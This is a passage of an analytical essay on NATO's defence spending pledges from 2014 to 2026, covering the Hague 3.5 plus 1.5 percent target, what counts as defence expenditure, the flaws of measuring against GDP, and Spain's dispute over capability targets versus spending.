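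After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the members' leaders took up the guideline themselves. Under NATO's *Wales Summit Declaration* (2014), members below 2 percent would stop their defence spending from falling, try to raise it in real terms when their economies grew, and "aim to move towards the 2% guideline within a decade". Members already spending 2 percent would "aim to continue to do so".

Governments could keep each of these promises while doing little to reach 2 percent. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) pointed out that the leaders had promised to halt the decline in cash terms, so a government could freeze its budget and let inflation shrink it. They had also chosen not to promise that defence spending would grow as fast as the economy. Suppose a country spends 1.3 percent of GDP on defence, and each year its economy grows by 2 percent and its defence budget by 1 percent, both after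 inflation. It increases its spending every year, as the leaders asked, but after ten years it spends only 1.18 percent of GDP. The last promise, to move towards 2 percent, did rule out a falling percentage, but Janes noted that any increase was enough for technical compliance, so a rise from 1.30 to 1.31 percent would count.

The ten-year deadline also made the promise easy to make. Techau thought it extremely unlikely that any of the governments that signed would still be in office in 2024, so they could leave the painful part of keeping it to their successors.

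In the *Vilnius Summit Communiqué* (2023), NATO leaders replaced "aim to move towards" with "an enduring commitment to invest at least 2%" of GDP every year, turning the guideline into a floor. They added that "in many cases" members would need to spend more. According to CSIS's *What Happened at NATO's Vilnius Summit?*, countries already far above 2% might find that phrase inadequate. The new promise was firmer than the old one but had no end date (AP, *NATO allies pledge to spend 2% of GDP on their militaries*).

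| Year | What members agreed to spend | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | "Endeavour" to meet 2 percent | No date announced |
| 2014 | "Aim to move towards" 2 percent | Within a decade |
| 2023 | "At least 2%" every year | No date |
| 2025 | "At least 3.5%" on core defence, "up to 1.5%" on related spending | 2035 |

The wording agreed at The Hague in June 2025 is the most demanding of the four. In the text NATO published, members agreed to "allocate at least 3.5% of GDP annually" to core defence by 2035 and to "account for up to 1.5%" of GDP in related spending. They also agreed to submit annual plans "showing a credible, incremental path" to the 3.5 percent, and to review the trajectory and balance of spending in 2029. The 2014 and 2023 promises came with a guideline that a fifth of defence spending should go on major equipment, but the leaders set no new equipment target at The Hague, as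 CSIS observed.

### How binding the 2025 promise is

Perot (2025), in a policy brief for a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, found that this text also leaves considerable room for interpretation. NATO's leaders normally write "we" in summit declarations, as they did when they committed to 2 percent at Vilnius. At The Hague they wrote "Allies commit", which can be read as meaning some allies. That reading suits Spain, whose government says it has an exemption. But the French version, which has equal standing, uses "les Alliés", meaning all of them. Perot thinks the ambiguity was probably deliberate.

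The annual plans are meant to prevent what Rutte called a hockey stick, in which spending stays flat for years and then jumps just before the deadline. NATO considered requiring an increase of 0.2 percent of GDP every year, which would have taken a country starting from 2 percent past 3.5 percent in 2033. Perot cites press reports that Belgium, Canada, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom opposed the rule, which NATO did not adopt.

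This matters because the target applies to the level of spending in a single year. Suppose two countries both spend 2 percent of GDP in 2025. One raises its spending by 0.15 points every year, while the other stays at 2 percent until 2032 and then adds half a point in each of the last three years. Both reach 3.5 percent on time. But if their economies stay the same size, the late starter will have spent less over the decade, by about 5 percent of one year's GDP, and will have fewer weapons and trained soldiers. Rutte also doubted that a defence ministry could absorb such a sudden increase.

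The 2029 review could encourage delay. The date fits NATO's schedule, since the alliance revises its capability targets (the forces and equipment it asks each member to provide) every four years and last did so in June 2025. But President Trump's term also ends in 2029, and Perot suggests that reluctant governments may do as little as they can until then and wait to see what the next administration wants. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), NATO's leaders wrote that members were "delivering on The Hague defence commitment" and left the commitment unchanged.

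### Where the percentages came from

At a press conference on 5 June 2025, Rutte called the 2 percent target of 2014 "plucked from the air", according to NATO's transcript. Ten years earlier, Techau had found no convincing reason why the figure should be 2 rather than 3 or 1.5. But he also reported that a senior NATO planning official repeatedly claimed that 2 percent would, almost by coincidence, pay for everything the alliance had identified as missing.

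*In defence of the 2 per cent* (Christie, 2017) objected that the 2014 pledge explicitly ties the percentage to military need, since members were to move towards it "with a view to meeting their NATO Capability Targets". The pledge does state that purpose, but this doesn't show that leaders calculated the figure from the cost of meeting the targets. A simpler explanation may be that the figure was familiar. By Techau's numbers, European members spent an average of 2 percent of GDP on defence in the late 1990s, so the guideline asked most of them to return to their recent level of spending.

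The 3.5 percent figure has a firmer basis. NATO adopted new regional defence plans in 2023, worked out which forces they required, and divided those forces among the members as capability targets. Defence ministers approved the targets on the day Rutte spoke, and he said the percentage was based on what they would cost. He said the largest gaps were in long-range missiles, air and missile defence, command systems and mobile land forces. Stoltenberg had already written in September 2024, before Trump's re-election, that members would need to spend significantly more than 2 percent. Perot thinks the plans would have pushed most countries towards 3 to 3.5 percent whoever was US president, but he doubts that NATO would have made the percentage an official target without Trump.

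Outsiders cannot check the calculation because the capability targets are secret. There is also reason to doubt Rutte's claim that it produced the same answer for every member. If the forces NATO asks of a country cost €15 billion a year, that is 3.75 percent of GDP for a €400 billion economy but 2.5 percent for a €600 billion one. A single percentage can be right for all 32 members only if NATO assigns military tasks strictly in proportion to GDP, and geography alone makes that unlikely. Before the summit, a reporter told Rutte that one member already believed it could meet its capability targets by spending 2 percent. Most likely, 3.5 percent is a reasonable estimate for the alliance as a whole, and the leaders applied it to each member because a common number is easier to agree on and explain.

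Politics played a larger part in setting the remaining 1.5 percent. When a Swedish reporter suggested it was there to bring the total to Trump's 5 percent, Rutte replied that the number was "always a bit of a guesstimate". He argued that a country spending 3.5 percent on its forces would clearly need to spend a little under half that amount on things like bridges strong enough for tanks. He also credited Trump with the whole increase, according to Defense News (2025). The Polish research institute OSW (2025) calls the 5 percent a compromise between American pressure, what Europeans could afford and what NATO's planners needed, which seems about right.

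### What counts as defence expenditure

For the 3.5 percent target, members kept the definition of defence spending they had used for the 2 percent target. NATO's published definition differs from what most people would call a defence budget. Only payments by the national government count, not those by regions or cities. Payments count in the year they are made, so a fighter jet ordered in 2026 and paid for in 2030 adds nothing to the 2026 figure.

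Pensions that a government pays directly to retired soldiers and to retired civilian staff of its military departments count in full as defence spending, but they add nothing to the forces it can field today. A country that used to have a large army can therefore report higher spending than a neighbour with identical forces. The old equipment guideline partly made up for this, because pensions and salaries did not count towards it.

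**Paramilitary forces.** Many countries have armed police, border troops or coast guards under the interior ministry. A government may count spending on such a force only in proportion to the members who are trained in military tactics, have military equipment, can work under direct military authority in deployed operations, and could realistically be sent abroad to support the army. If a quarter of a gendarmerie meets these conditions, a quarter of its cost counts. The conditions are sensible, but "realistically" leaves a lot to the government's judgement.

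Military research and development counts toward the target, even when a project fails to produce equipment. A government may also count the military part of activities with both civilian and military uses, such as airfields or weather services, if it can identify or estimate that part.

**Stockpiles and operations.** Reserves of finished equipment and supplies for the armed forces count. So do peacekeeping and humanitarian operations, whichever ministry pays for them, and the destruction of old weapons.

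When one NATO member gives another military aid, the donor counts it as defence spending and the recipient does not, so the same money is not counted twice.

**Aid to partners such as Ukraine.** NATO's published rules on this aid conflict. According to a NATO page last updated in June 2026, a government can count money it pays into NATO-managed trust funds that all members have approved, but direct military aid is "not eligible". A country therefore cannot count shells it sends from its own depots, although it can count the new shells it buys to replace them as ordinary equipment. At The Hague a year earlier, however, the leaders had agreed to include "direct contributions towards Ukraine's defence and its defence industry", without specifying whether this aid belongs in the 3.5 or the 1.5 percent. The leaders' decision presumably prevails, in which case payments for American weapons under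 PURL should count too.

**Common infrastructure.** A member can count its payments into NATO's shared infrastructure only "to the extent of that country's net contribution". Read literally, this would let Germany count only €13 million of what it paid in 2024, because it got the rest back for projects it was carrying out. Spain received nothing, so it could count its whole payment. Lithuania received more than it paid in, and it is unclear whether it should subtract the difference from its total. These amounts are too small to change any member's percentage noticeably.

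Civil defence, meaning the protection of the population through things like shelters and emergency services, does not count. Neither do payments for war damage.

### The 1.5 percent category

The related spending has no comparable definition. At The Hague the leaders gave an open-ended list of examples: protecting critical infrastructure, defending networks, preparing civilians, encouraging innovation and strengthening the defence industry. A government could count much of its ordinary spending under these headings. Before the summit, reporters asked whether spending on climate change would qualify.

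Under the declaration, members will "allocate" the 3.5 percent but only "account for" the 1.5 percent, which suggests that they may count existing spending towards the 1.5 percent. Perot reads the declaration's annual plans as covering only core defence.

In the best-known test case, Italy's government was considering by July 2025 whether to count a roughly €13.5 billion bridge over the Strait of Messina, between Sicily and the mainland. Perot found the bridge's contribution to NATO's security far from obvious, at least against Russia. Italy has a case, since an army could drive over the bridge, and Rutte defended the category by saying that tanks need bridges to cross. But the same reasoning would let governments count most large bridges in Europe. NATO's leaders set no test for whether a government is building something because of its military use or would have built it anyway.

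The amount in dispute is small. If Italy spent the €13.5 billion evenly over ten years, it would come to about 0.06 percent of GDP a year, or 4 percent of what Italy may count in this category. Ordinary items like railway maintenance, cybersecurity and industrial subsidies add far more to the total but get little press coverage.

NATO members can count up to 1.5 percent of GDP in defence-related spending toward the 5 percent target, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO adopts new 5% GDP defence spending target at The Hague summit*. A country that spends 3 percent on core defence and 3 percent on related items therefore reaches 4.5 percent, not 6. The limit protects the 3.5 percent core target, because extra spending on items such as roads cannot make up for a shortfall in core spending. A country whose core spending exceeds 3.5 percent needs less related spending to reach 5 percent.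 Estonia and Lithuania plan to spend 5 percent or more on core defence alone from 2026, according to ICDS's *NATO's New Defence Spending Target* (2026). The same commentary calls the related category "rather broad" and expects Denmark, Germany and Poland to fill it readily, although their own commitments mention only the 3.5 percent.

### One budget, several percentages

Relabelling means counting existing government spending under a heading that qualifies for the target. The hypothetical country below has a GDP of €500 billion, so each percentage point of GDP is €5 billion. All amounts are in billions of euros.

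| Budget line | Spent | Counts as core defence | Counts as related spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces, including equipment and research | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Military pensions | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Paramilitary police, a quarter of them deployable | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ukraine aid through a NATO trust fund | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Direct military aid to Ukraine | 0.6 | 0 or 0.6 | 0 |
| Civil defence | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
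| Cybersecurity | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Roads, railways and ports that armies could use | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Grants for industry and innovation | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 18.9 | 9.8 or 10.4 | 7.0 |

The armed forces alone cost 1.6 percent of GDP. By NATO's definition the country spends 1.96 percent, just short of the old target. If it counts its direct aid to Ukraine as core defence, it spends 2.08 percent and meets the target. If the interior ministry then decides that half of the paramilitary police are deployable rather than a quarter, the figure rises to 2.18 percent. Adding the related spending brings the total to 3.58 percent, well over halfway to the 5 percent target, without the country recruiting more soldiers or buying more weapons.

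Some reclassification is legitimate. Spending on a coast guard that really could fight alongside the navy should count towards defence, and a government that left it out would understate its effort. But a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell whether a government has corrected its figure or inflated it.

Relabelling alone would not get this country to the target. Even with the generous count of its police, it has to find another €6.6 billion a year to reach 3.5 percent of GDP on core defence, an increase of 60 percent, and no plausible reclassification would yield that much. But the government needs only about 1.4 percent of GDP in new money (€6.6 billion for core defence and €0.5 billion for related spending), less than half the rise in the target from 2 to 5 percent, because it was already spending the rest.

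In the estimates that NATO published in June 2025, six members spent exactly 2.00 percent of GDP that year, so governments were evidently working towards the target. Italy's reported spending rose by 35 percent in real terms in one year, from 1.50 to 2.01 percent of GDP. The totals do not show how much of the increase was new money and how much was existing spending that Italy had not previously reported.

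### Dividing by GDP

A country's percentage rises whenever its defence spending grows faster than its economy, or shrinks more slowly. This happened in several countries in 2020, during the pandemic.

| Country | Real change in defence spending, 2020 | Share of GDP, 2019 | Share of GDP, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | −1.5% | 0.90% | 1.00% |
| Croatia | −3.0% | 1.60% | 1.70% |
| Portugal | −4.7% | 1.37% | 1.43% |

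All three cut their defence spending and moved closer to the target, because their economies shrank even more.

Norway had the opposite experience. Between 2020 and 2022 it raised defence spending from 68 billion to 84 billion kroner, but that spending fell from 1.97 to 1.46 percent of GDP because soaring prices for its oil and gas exports inflated GDP. Energy prices also distorted the figures used to correct for inflation. NATO's tables show Norwegian defence spending falling by about a tenth in real terms in both 2021 and 2022. The figures for 2022 imply that prices rose by 28 percent in one year, which reflects the price of Norway's gas exports much more than the cost of its soldiers.

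NATO softens this problem only in its common budgets, where members' cost shares depend on a two-year average of national income. Dividing Spain's 2020 spending by its average GDP for 2019 and 2020 would give about 0.94 percent instead of 1.00 percent.

Statisticians also revise GDP for years afterwards, so a country that met a target can later turn out to have missed it. At the Wales summit, David Cameron said Britain was one of only four members spending 2 percent (UK government, 2014). Techau also counted four that year, including Estonia. Estonia's 2014 figure is now 1.90 percent, and CSIS counts three. Lithuania's figure is 1.95 percent for both 2018 and 2021, although according to a note to the tables it reached 2 percent on the GDP figures available at the time.

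Luxembourg's figures suggest that even the measure of national income used to calculate the share is negotiable. Its reported share nearly doubled in 2023, from 0.56 to 1.06 percent, while its real spending rose by 28 percent. The economy did not shrink by the third needed to explain the difference, so the most likely explanation is a switch from GDP to GNI, which leaves out the large part of Luxembourg's output that goes to foreign investors and cross-border workers. GNI is arguably the fairer measure of what Luxembourg can afford. Measured against GDP, its 2.00 percent for 2025 would be roughly 1.4 percent.

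Techau mentions a proposal to measure defence against total government spending instead of GDP, because that would reveal a government's priorities. But it would make states with large public health and pension systems look less committed than others that spend the same share of GDP on defence. A country that spends 2 percent of GDP on defence would score 4 percent if its government spends half of GDP, and 5.7 percent if its government spends 35 percent. GDP has survived as the measure mainly because it is simple. Techau says anyone can grasp the 2 percent target and see who has met it.

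### American spending outside Europe

NATO's definition counts spending on forces wherever they are stationed, so American forces in the Pacific count in full, as do French and British forces overseas. The rule matters most for the United States because of its size. Techau noted that the American share of all allied defence spending rose from 59 percent in 1995 to an expected 70 percent or more in 2015, but conceded that not all of this money was for Europe.

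Separating the European part would be difficult. A nuclear submarine deters Russia and China at once, and a transport aircraft based in the United States can fly to Europe or Asia. Any division would depend on assumptions that governments would dispute, whereas anyone can at least look up the total.

The United States spent an estimated 3.22 percent of GDP on defence in 2025. Even if only spending that served the alliance counted, it would meet the 2 percent guideline as long as at least 62 percent of its spending qualified. Rutte confirmed that the new 3.5 percent target also applies to the United States, which fell short of it in 2025 even with all its defence spending worldwide included. On NATO's estimates for that year, it would have had to spend about $85 billion more to reach the target.

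## Judging members by money spent or by forces provided

The share of GDP a country spends on defence doesn't show which forces it could send if Russia attacked an ally. NATO therefore also gives each member capability targets, which list the forces and equipment it should provide. A member can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and governments tend to prefer whichever makes them look better.

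### The case for each measure

The main argument for judging members by money spent is that outsiders can check it. NATO publishes each member's defence spending as a share of GDP every year, and although creative accounting can shift the figure by a few tenths of a point, a country that spends 1.3 percent cannot plausibly claim to spend 2.5. Governments also control spending directly. A parliament can raise the budget this year, whereas a new brigade depends on recruits, factories and years of training. If allies waited to judge the brigade, they would learn too late that a government had never paid for it.

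Fairness is another argument for judging members by money spent. A country that spends 4 percent of its income on defence carries a heavier burden than one that spends 1.5 percent, however wisely the second spends. El Español's *Rutte avisa a Europa* (2026) reports that Rutte appealed to this kind of fairness in Berlin in September 2026, when he said that Europe could not go on spending so much less than the United States. Defenders of the percentage target accept that money is only an input, but a writer for the American defence site War on the Rocks argued that "what you get has a lot to do with what you paid".

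The first argument for judging members by the forces they provide is that money doesn't deter anyone until a government has turned it into forces. A spending target can also reward waste. Suppose NATO asks two members for the same brigade, and one maintains it for €2 billion a year while the other, with worse contracts, pays €3 billion. The second looks more generous, although its allies get no more from it. If the first finds further savings, its defence spending falls as a share of GDP and its allies complain.

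Capability targets can also fit the task to the country, which a spending percentage does not do. Lapsley and Vandier (2025), in *Why NATO's Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance*, point out that a member on the eastern border needs barracks, training areas and fuel stores for arriving allies, while members further away need heavy trucks, railway wagons and ferries to get their forces there.

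Spending targets and capability targets can work together. Around January 2025 Admiral Rob Bauer, then the chair of NATO's Military Committee, told Reuters that new capability targets would help people understand why members needed to spend more than 2 percent. "The delta is what you need to buy," he said, as Siebold reported. The dispute begins when a government accepts its capability targets but rejects the spending said to be needed to meet them. Its allies then have to decide whether they trust the checks on capabilities enough to stop judging it by its spending.

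### How war plans become national targets

NATO draws up the lists through its Defence Planning Process, which runs in four-year cycles. As NATO (2025) describes it, members first agree on the number, size and kind of operations the alliance should be able to conduct. NATO's two strategic commands, one for current operations and one for developing future forces, then work out what those operations would require. They compile these requirements into a single list for the whole alliance, called the Minimum Capability Requirements.

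The commands then divide the list into a package for each member, with priorities and deadlines. They are supposed to apply two principles, "fair burden-sharing" and "reasonable challenge". The second presumably means that a target should be difficult but achievable for the country. The process covers up to 20 years ahead.

Members examine each other's packages and approve them by "consensus minus one", meaning that everyone except the country concerned has to agree. A government therefore cannot veto its own capability targets, although it can block the common budget for all 32 members. Defence ministers adopt the packages and commit to including them in their national plans.

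The rule has limited force because a government can receive targets it dislikes and then fail to meet them. Angus Lapsley, a senior NATO official, and Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads the command for future forces, acknowledge that NATO cannot compel members to raise taxes, spend on defence or conscript their citizens. The commands therefore seek agreement early. Vandier said in March 2025 that 80 percent of allies had accepted the proposed targets, including some large members that did not usually accept them (Defense News, 2025).

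The targets in that round were about 30 percent higher than in the previous one. Lapsley and Vandier explain that for thirty years planners had asked for heavy forces for collective defence, while operations, mostly outside NATO territory, needed lighter ones. The 2025 targets follow from specific war plans, so the commands might ask one ally for a corps to defend a particular area and others for the units that support it. NATO also wanted to reduce the United States' share of the targets, so a European member's targets could grow even where the alliance as a whole needed nothing more.

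NATO has also started to define targets by what a force can achieve. Its template for an armoured brigade specifies set numbers of tanks, artillery pieces and infantry vehicles, but an ally may propose a different mix, perhaps with more drones, if NATO confirms through modelling that it would do the same job. This allows cheaper solutions, but it makes delivery harder to judge than by counting tanks, because only specialists can assess a simulation.

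### Who judges delivery, and why outsiders cannot see the result

Every two years members fill in a survey about their forces, plans and budgets. NATO's civilian staff, with help from the two commands, then write a detailed analysis of each country, including the commands' view of what that country's plans mean for the general who would lead NATO's forces in a European war. The Defence Policy and Planning Committee, on which all members sit, reviews the analyses, again by consensus minus one. A summary goes to the Council and then to defence ministers, normally in June of even-numbered years.

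This is a fairly strong system of peer review. The country under review supplies much of the evidence, but it does not write the assessment and cannot block it. Other governments have reason to read the assessment critically, because their soldiers may depend on the forces it describes.

The targets and assessments are confidential for a good military reason, since a list of missing air-defence batteries would help an attacker choose where to strike. Secrecy also protects governments that have fallen short, and voters and most journalists must rely on what governments choose to disclose. In July 2026 Spain's foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, said that three allies had not delivered all the capabilities NATO had requested, but his ministry would not name them. Government sources told El Periódico (*El Gobierno lanza una nueva narrativa para defender su oposición al 5%*, 2026) that at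 least one was a large country, but that only NATO could make the names public.

### Spain's two letters

Spain has argued more forcefully than any other NATO country for judging members by their capabilities instead of their spending. On 19 June 2025, days before the Hague summit, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez wrote to Rutte that Spain could not commit to a specific share of GDP. He called the 5 percent target "unreasonable and counterproductive" (De La Feld, 2025). The summit declaration needed every member's consent, so the letter put the agreement at risk.

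Rutte (2025) replied on 22 June that he understood Spain to be "convinced" it could meet its capability targets with less money, but he did not say that he agreed. He confirmed that the summit agreement would give Spain "the flexibility to determine its own sovereign path" towards the targets, to decide the annual resources it needed as a share of GDP, and to submit its own annual plans. He also mentioned the review planned for 2029.

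Sánchez (2025) replied the same day that Spain would accept the declaration on the understanding that it was committing to meet the targets "on time and in full regardless of the share of GDP that it entails".

Sánchez then announced on television that Spain would not spend 5 percent. He said the text no longer applied the target to "all allies" (AP, *Spain reaches deal with NATO ahead of summit*). He put the necessary spending at 2.1 percent, "nothing more, nothing less" (Fortune, 2025). Rutte disagreed the next day, saying that Spain had no opt-out and that NATO was "absolutely convinced" Spain would have to spend 3.5 percent to reach the targets (The Brussels Times, *Trump attends 'historic' NATO summit as Europe submits to 5% target*). A NATO diplomat told AFP that the letter only affirmed every ally's right to chart its own course (*Spain publishes NATO letter to back spending exemption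 claim*).

Rutte's letter supports his reading better than Sánchez's, because it gives Spain flexibility in how it reaches the goal but does not exempt it from the goal. Sánchez may also have promised more than he intended. If meeting the targets does cost 3.5 percent of GDP, a promise to meet them in full "regardless of the share of GDP" is a promise to spend 3.5 percent.

### Could 2.1 percent be enough?

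The difference between 2.1 and 3.5 percent of Spain's 2026 GDP is about €25 billion a year, or 70 percent of the country's current defence budget. The 2.1 percent estimate came from the Spanish military, according to AFP, and outsiders cannot check either estimate.

Spain's distance from Russia cannot explain the gap, since both sides are pricing the same list. Lower costs could explain part of it. Suppose the list would cost 3.5 percent of GDP at the prices NATO's planners assume, with 40 percent of that for equipment and 60 percent for salaries and other local costs. If Spain pays the same as everyone else for equipment, its local costs would have to be a third of what the planners assume to bring the total down to 2.1 percent, which is hard to believe. It is more plausible that Spain expects to deliver some of the equipment later than NATO would like, or that Rutte applied the alliance's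 average figure to a country that needs somewhat less.

Spain's best evidence is the assessment that NATO completed in June 2026. *Press conference by the President of the Government of Spain, Pedro Sánchez* (2026), a transcript from the prime minister's office, La Moncloa, records Sánchez saying at the Ankara summit that NATO's planning committee had found that Spain met its targets for 2026, and that Spain ranked seventh of 32 members. The day before, La Voz de Galicia's *Sánchez tratará de rebatir las críticas de Trump* (2026), drawing on the news agency EFE, gave 2025 as the year for the same targets.

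Whichever year is right, the finding covers an early milestone. Ministers had adopted the larger list only a year before, so most of the forces that counted in June 2026 must have come from earlier programmes. A country can be on schedule in the first year of a ten-year plan without having the money for the last five. The Catalan newspaper Ara reported that NATO had never believed Spain's calculation, and one good assessment would give the alliance little reason to accept it now.

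Independent Spanish analysts take a middle position. Alberto Bueno of the University of Granada told Soler (2026), in *Madrid’s military mathematics*, that the first real test will be the 2029 review, when allies should be able to see whether the investment has produced forces Spain can deploy. He also thinks the country lacks a long-term plan, whatever percentage it spends. Guillem Colom of Pablo de Olavide University sees the investment as a continuation of old modernisation programmes. He thinks this suits Spain's politics and finances but could leave the country only partly aligned with NATO's most urgent needs. Roughly €2 billion of the €10.5 billion defence plan that Spain adopted in 2025 was for new defence and deterrence capabilities.

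The government's estimate of what the alternative would cost also seems too high. La Moncloa's *Spain in NATO* (2026) puts the additional defence spending at around €600 billion over a decade, or more than €780 billion with broader security spending. But raising defence spending from 2 to 3.5 percent of GDP overnight would cost Spain about €27 billion a year, or €270 billion over ten years at today's GDP. A gradual rise would cost about half as much. Growth and inflation would increase these sums, but not to €600 billion. Spending 3.5 percent for ten years would cost close to €600 billion in total, so the government may have included existing spending.

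### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

In March 2026 Rutte congratulated Sánchez on the extra billions for defence and repeated that Spain would have to reach 3.5 percent of GDP, according to Ara's *Rutte congratulates Sánchez on the "billions and billions" allocated to defense* (2026). Spain did not change its position at the Ankara summit in July. On 29 November Sánchez lost the general election. The conservative People's Party won 132 of the 350 seats in Congress and the far-right Vox won 52, which together make a majority.

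The change of government may narrow the gap only a little. Alberto Núñez Feijóo, who leads the People's Party, made defence spending depend on an audit of the public finances. He said he would stay at 2.3 percent if he could not reach 2.4, according to Europa Press' *Feijóo supedita el gasto en Defensa a auditoría de gasto previa* (2026). Neither his party nor Vox committed to 5 percent in its manifesto. Defence24's *Spain after Sánchez* calculated what most of these levels would cost.

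| Share of GDP | Cost a year at 2026 GDP | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | €35.4bn | Spending in 2026 |
| 2.1% | about €37bn | Sánchez's estimate of what the targets need |
| 2.3–2.4% | €40.7–42.5bn | Feijóo, depending on the audit |
| 3.5% | nearly €62bn | NATO's estimate of what the targets need |
| 5.0% | about €88.5bn | The Hague pledge, with related spending |

On 1 December Rutte said he would let Feijóo form a government before telling him what to do, according to El Español's *El secretario general de la OTAN expresa su "plena confianza en España* (2026). But US State Department officials said the same day that they expected the new government to follow the Hague path, Europa Press' *EEUU espera que el nuevo Gobierno se comprometa a elevar el gasto* reported.

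### Denmark's deployments and Greece's budget

Spain also points to its soldiers abroad, as Denmark did for many years. In 2014 Denmark spent about 1.2 percent of GDP on defence, far below the guideline. But Danish troops had fought in one of the most dangerous parts of Afghanistan, where 43 of them died, one of the highest losses per head of population in the coalition. Danish fighter jets also bombed targets in Libya in 2011. Danish politicians could fairly say that their country sent forces when its allies asked.

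Greece spent about 2.2 percent of GDP on defence in 2014, making it one of three members to reach 2 percent. Its small contingent in Afghanistan suffered no deaths, and it mainly provided bases for the Libya campaign. Greece keeps more than a thousand tanks, largely because of its rivalry with Türkiye. Much of its defence budget therefore paid for protection against an ally, but all of it counted toward the 2 percent target.

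On deployments Denmark was clearly the better ally in those years. But sending a few hundred experienced soldiers to Helmand is weak evidence that a country could help to hold the Baltic states against a Russian army, which takes large numbers of brigades and large amounts of ammunition and air defence. Denmark seems to have accepted this. According to ICDS, it will spend more than 3 percent of GDP on defence in 2026, and Greece will spend 3.65 percent. Greece already exceeds the core target for 2035, but its spending is no better a guide than it was in 2014 to how many Greek tanks would be available to defend anyone else.

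Spain's deployments are stronger evidence than Denmark's were, because many of them are on NATO's eastern border. Close to 3,000 Spanish personnel serve in NATO missions, and La Moncloa claims that no ally has more troops outside its own territory on the eastern flank. At Ankara, Sánchez made a narrower claim, limited to NATO's ground forces on the flank. The ranking may not last. Germany is moving a brigade of about 5,000 to Lithuania by 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO* (2026).

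### Two attempts at a compromise

The rule that members should spend at least 20 percent of their defence budgets on major equipment, including related research, is meant to link the spending target to forces. The Congressional Research Service reports that eight members met the rule in 2014 and all members did in 2025. ICDS expects every member except Norway to meet it in 2026.

The 20 percent equipment rule is a useful check on budgets that go almost entirely on salaries, as Greece's did. In 2014 Greece met the target of spending 2 percent of GDP on defence, but only about 8 percent of its defence budget went on equipment. Denmark, which spent about 11 percent on equipment, missed both targets.

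But measuring equipment spending as a share of the defence budget can mislead. A country that spends 3.2 percent of GDP on defence and 19 percent of that on equipment misses the 20 percent target, though its equipment spending is 0.61 percent of GDP. A country that spends 2 percent of GDP on defence and 20 percent of that on equipment meets the target with 0.40 percent. Spain, with 44 percent of a 2 percent budget, spends 0.88 percent. The rule also doesn't count the crews, fuel and maintenance that make equipment usable, and a government could raise its equipment share by cutting its training budget.

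Equipment spending also rises before the equipment arrives. Spain's rose from about €6.9 billion in 2024 to almost €15 billion in 2025, but its forces did not receive twice as many new weapons that year. Part of the money was advance finance from the industry ministry for 35 modernisation programmes that run until 2042.

The other compromise was the formula "cash, capabilities, contributions", which NATO adopted in 2017. Members agreed to write annual national plans on how they would reach 2 percent, invest in the forces NATO needed and contribute to its missions. The formula recognised Denmark's contribution in Afghanistan and showed how narrow Greece's effort was, so it described burden-sharing better than any single number.

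It did not settle arguments, though, because NATO never set how much of one of the three would make up for a shortfall in another, such as how many soldiers in Latvia would offset a missing half a percent of GDP. Each government could therefore stress whichever item suited it. Spain's 2026 report does much the same, with separate chapters on investment, missions and industry. A minimum on each item would be harder to evade, but members would have to agree on a minimum for deployments, and countries that need their troops at home on the Russian border would reasonably object.

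### How far money turns into forces

The June 2026 assessment comes closest to a direct test of whether spending predicts forces, but only fragments of it are public. If the Spanish account is accurate, Spain met its force targets while spending 2 percent of GDP, and at least one large ally missed its own. That ally almost certainly met the old 2 percent spending target, because ICDS lists only Albania, Czechia and Slovenia as below it in 2025, and none of them is large. This suggests that the two measures can diverge a good deal, although the evidence comes from the Spanish government, which has an interest in that conclusion.

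In 2024 NATO officials reportedly judged that members could provide no more than 5 percent of the air defence needed to protect central and eastern Europe from a full-scale attack, even though two-thirds of members spent 2 percent of GDP on defence that year. However, forces depend on many years of spending, and many members had only recently reached 2 percent. Suppose equipment lasts 20 years and every country spends a fifth of its defence budget on it. A country that spent 2 percent of GDP in all 20 years has bought equipment worth 8 percent of one year's GDP. A country that spent 1 percent for 19 years and then 2 percent in the last has bought 4.2 percent, about half as much, though both report the same spending in that last year. The shortage of air defence is therefore a reason not to judge members by one year's spending, but it does not show that money fails to buy forces.

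The same percentage of GDP also buys different things in rich and poor countries, even if, for example, both have 10 million people and spend 2 percent.

| | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | €80,000 | €20,000 |
| Defence budget | €16bn | €4bn |
| Cost of one soldier (1.5 times income per person) | €120,000 | €30,000 |
| Soldiers, with half the budget | about 67,000 | about 67,000 |
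| Fighters at €100m each, with a fifth of the budget | 32 | 8 |

Suppose two members have equal populations and spend the same share of GDP on defence, but one has a quarter of the other's income. Wages rise and fall with national income, so both can afford the same number of soldiers. Fighter jets cost the same everywhere, so the poorer member can buy only a quarter as many. A GDP target therefore tends to produce large, lightly equipped armies in poorer members, unless allies give them equipment or share it.

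Rapid increases in spending can also raise prices instead of buying more weapons. La Moncloa reports that weapons and ammunition prices have risen more than 20 percent since 2022 in countries with comparable data, twice the increase for manufactured goods in general. If a government raises its weapons budget by 20 percent and adjusts for general manufacturing prices, it will report a real increase of about 9 percent, though it can buy no more weapons than before. Spain has an obvious motive for stressing this, but manufacturers that cannot expand production quickly will charge more when every government orders at once.

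European countries also lose money by duplicating one another's work. In 2017 the European Commission counted 178 types of major weapon system in the EU and 30 in the United States. Each type needs its own spare parts, training and upgrades, and short production runs make each unit more expensive. European countries therefore get less for their combined budget than the United States would for the same amount, even if each government spends its part sensibly.

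Some defence spending produces no forces. ICDS notes the cancellation of the Future Combat Air System, a European fighter project, and of Germany's F126 frigates. The money governments had already spent on them counted towards their spending targets, but neither project will add aircraft or ships to the forces NATO can call on.

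## Checking members' reports and responding to shortfalls

A spending target has little force unless someone checks whether governments meet it and responds when they don't. NATO relies on figures from its members' own defence ministries and has no penalty for governments that fall short. The United States has tried to create one, most recently in June 2026, when Pete Hegseth said that American payments into NATO's common budgets would depend on what other members spend on defence.

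### The record at 2 percent

| Year | Members at 2 percent of GDP | Members counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 27 |
| 2022 | 7 | 29 |
| 2023 | 10 | 30 |
| 2024 | 18 | 31 |
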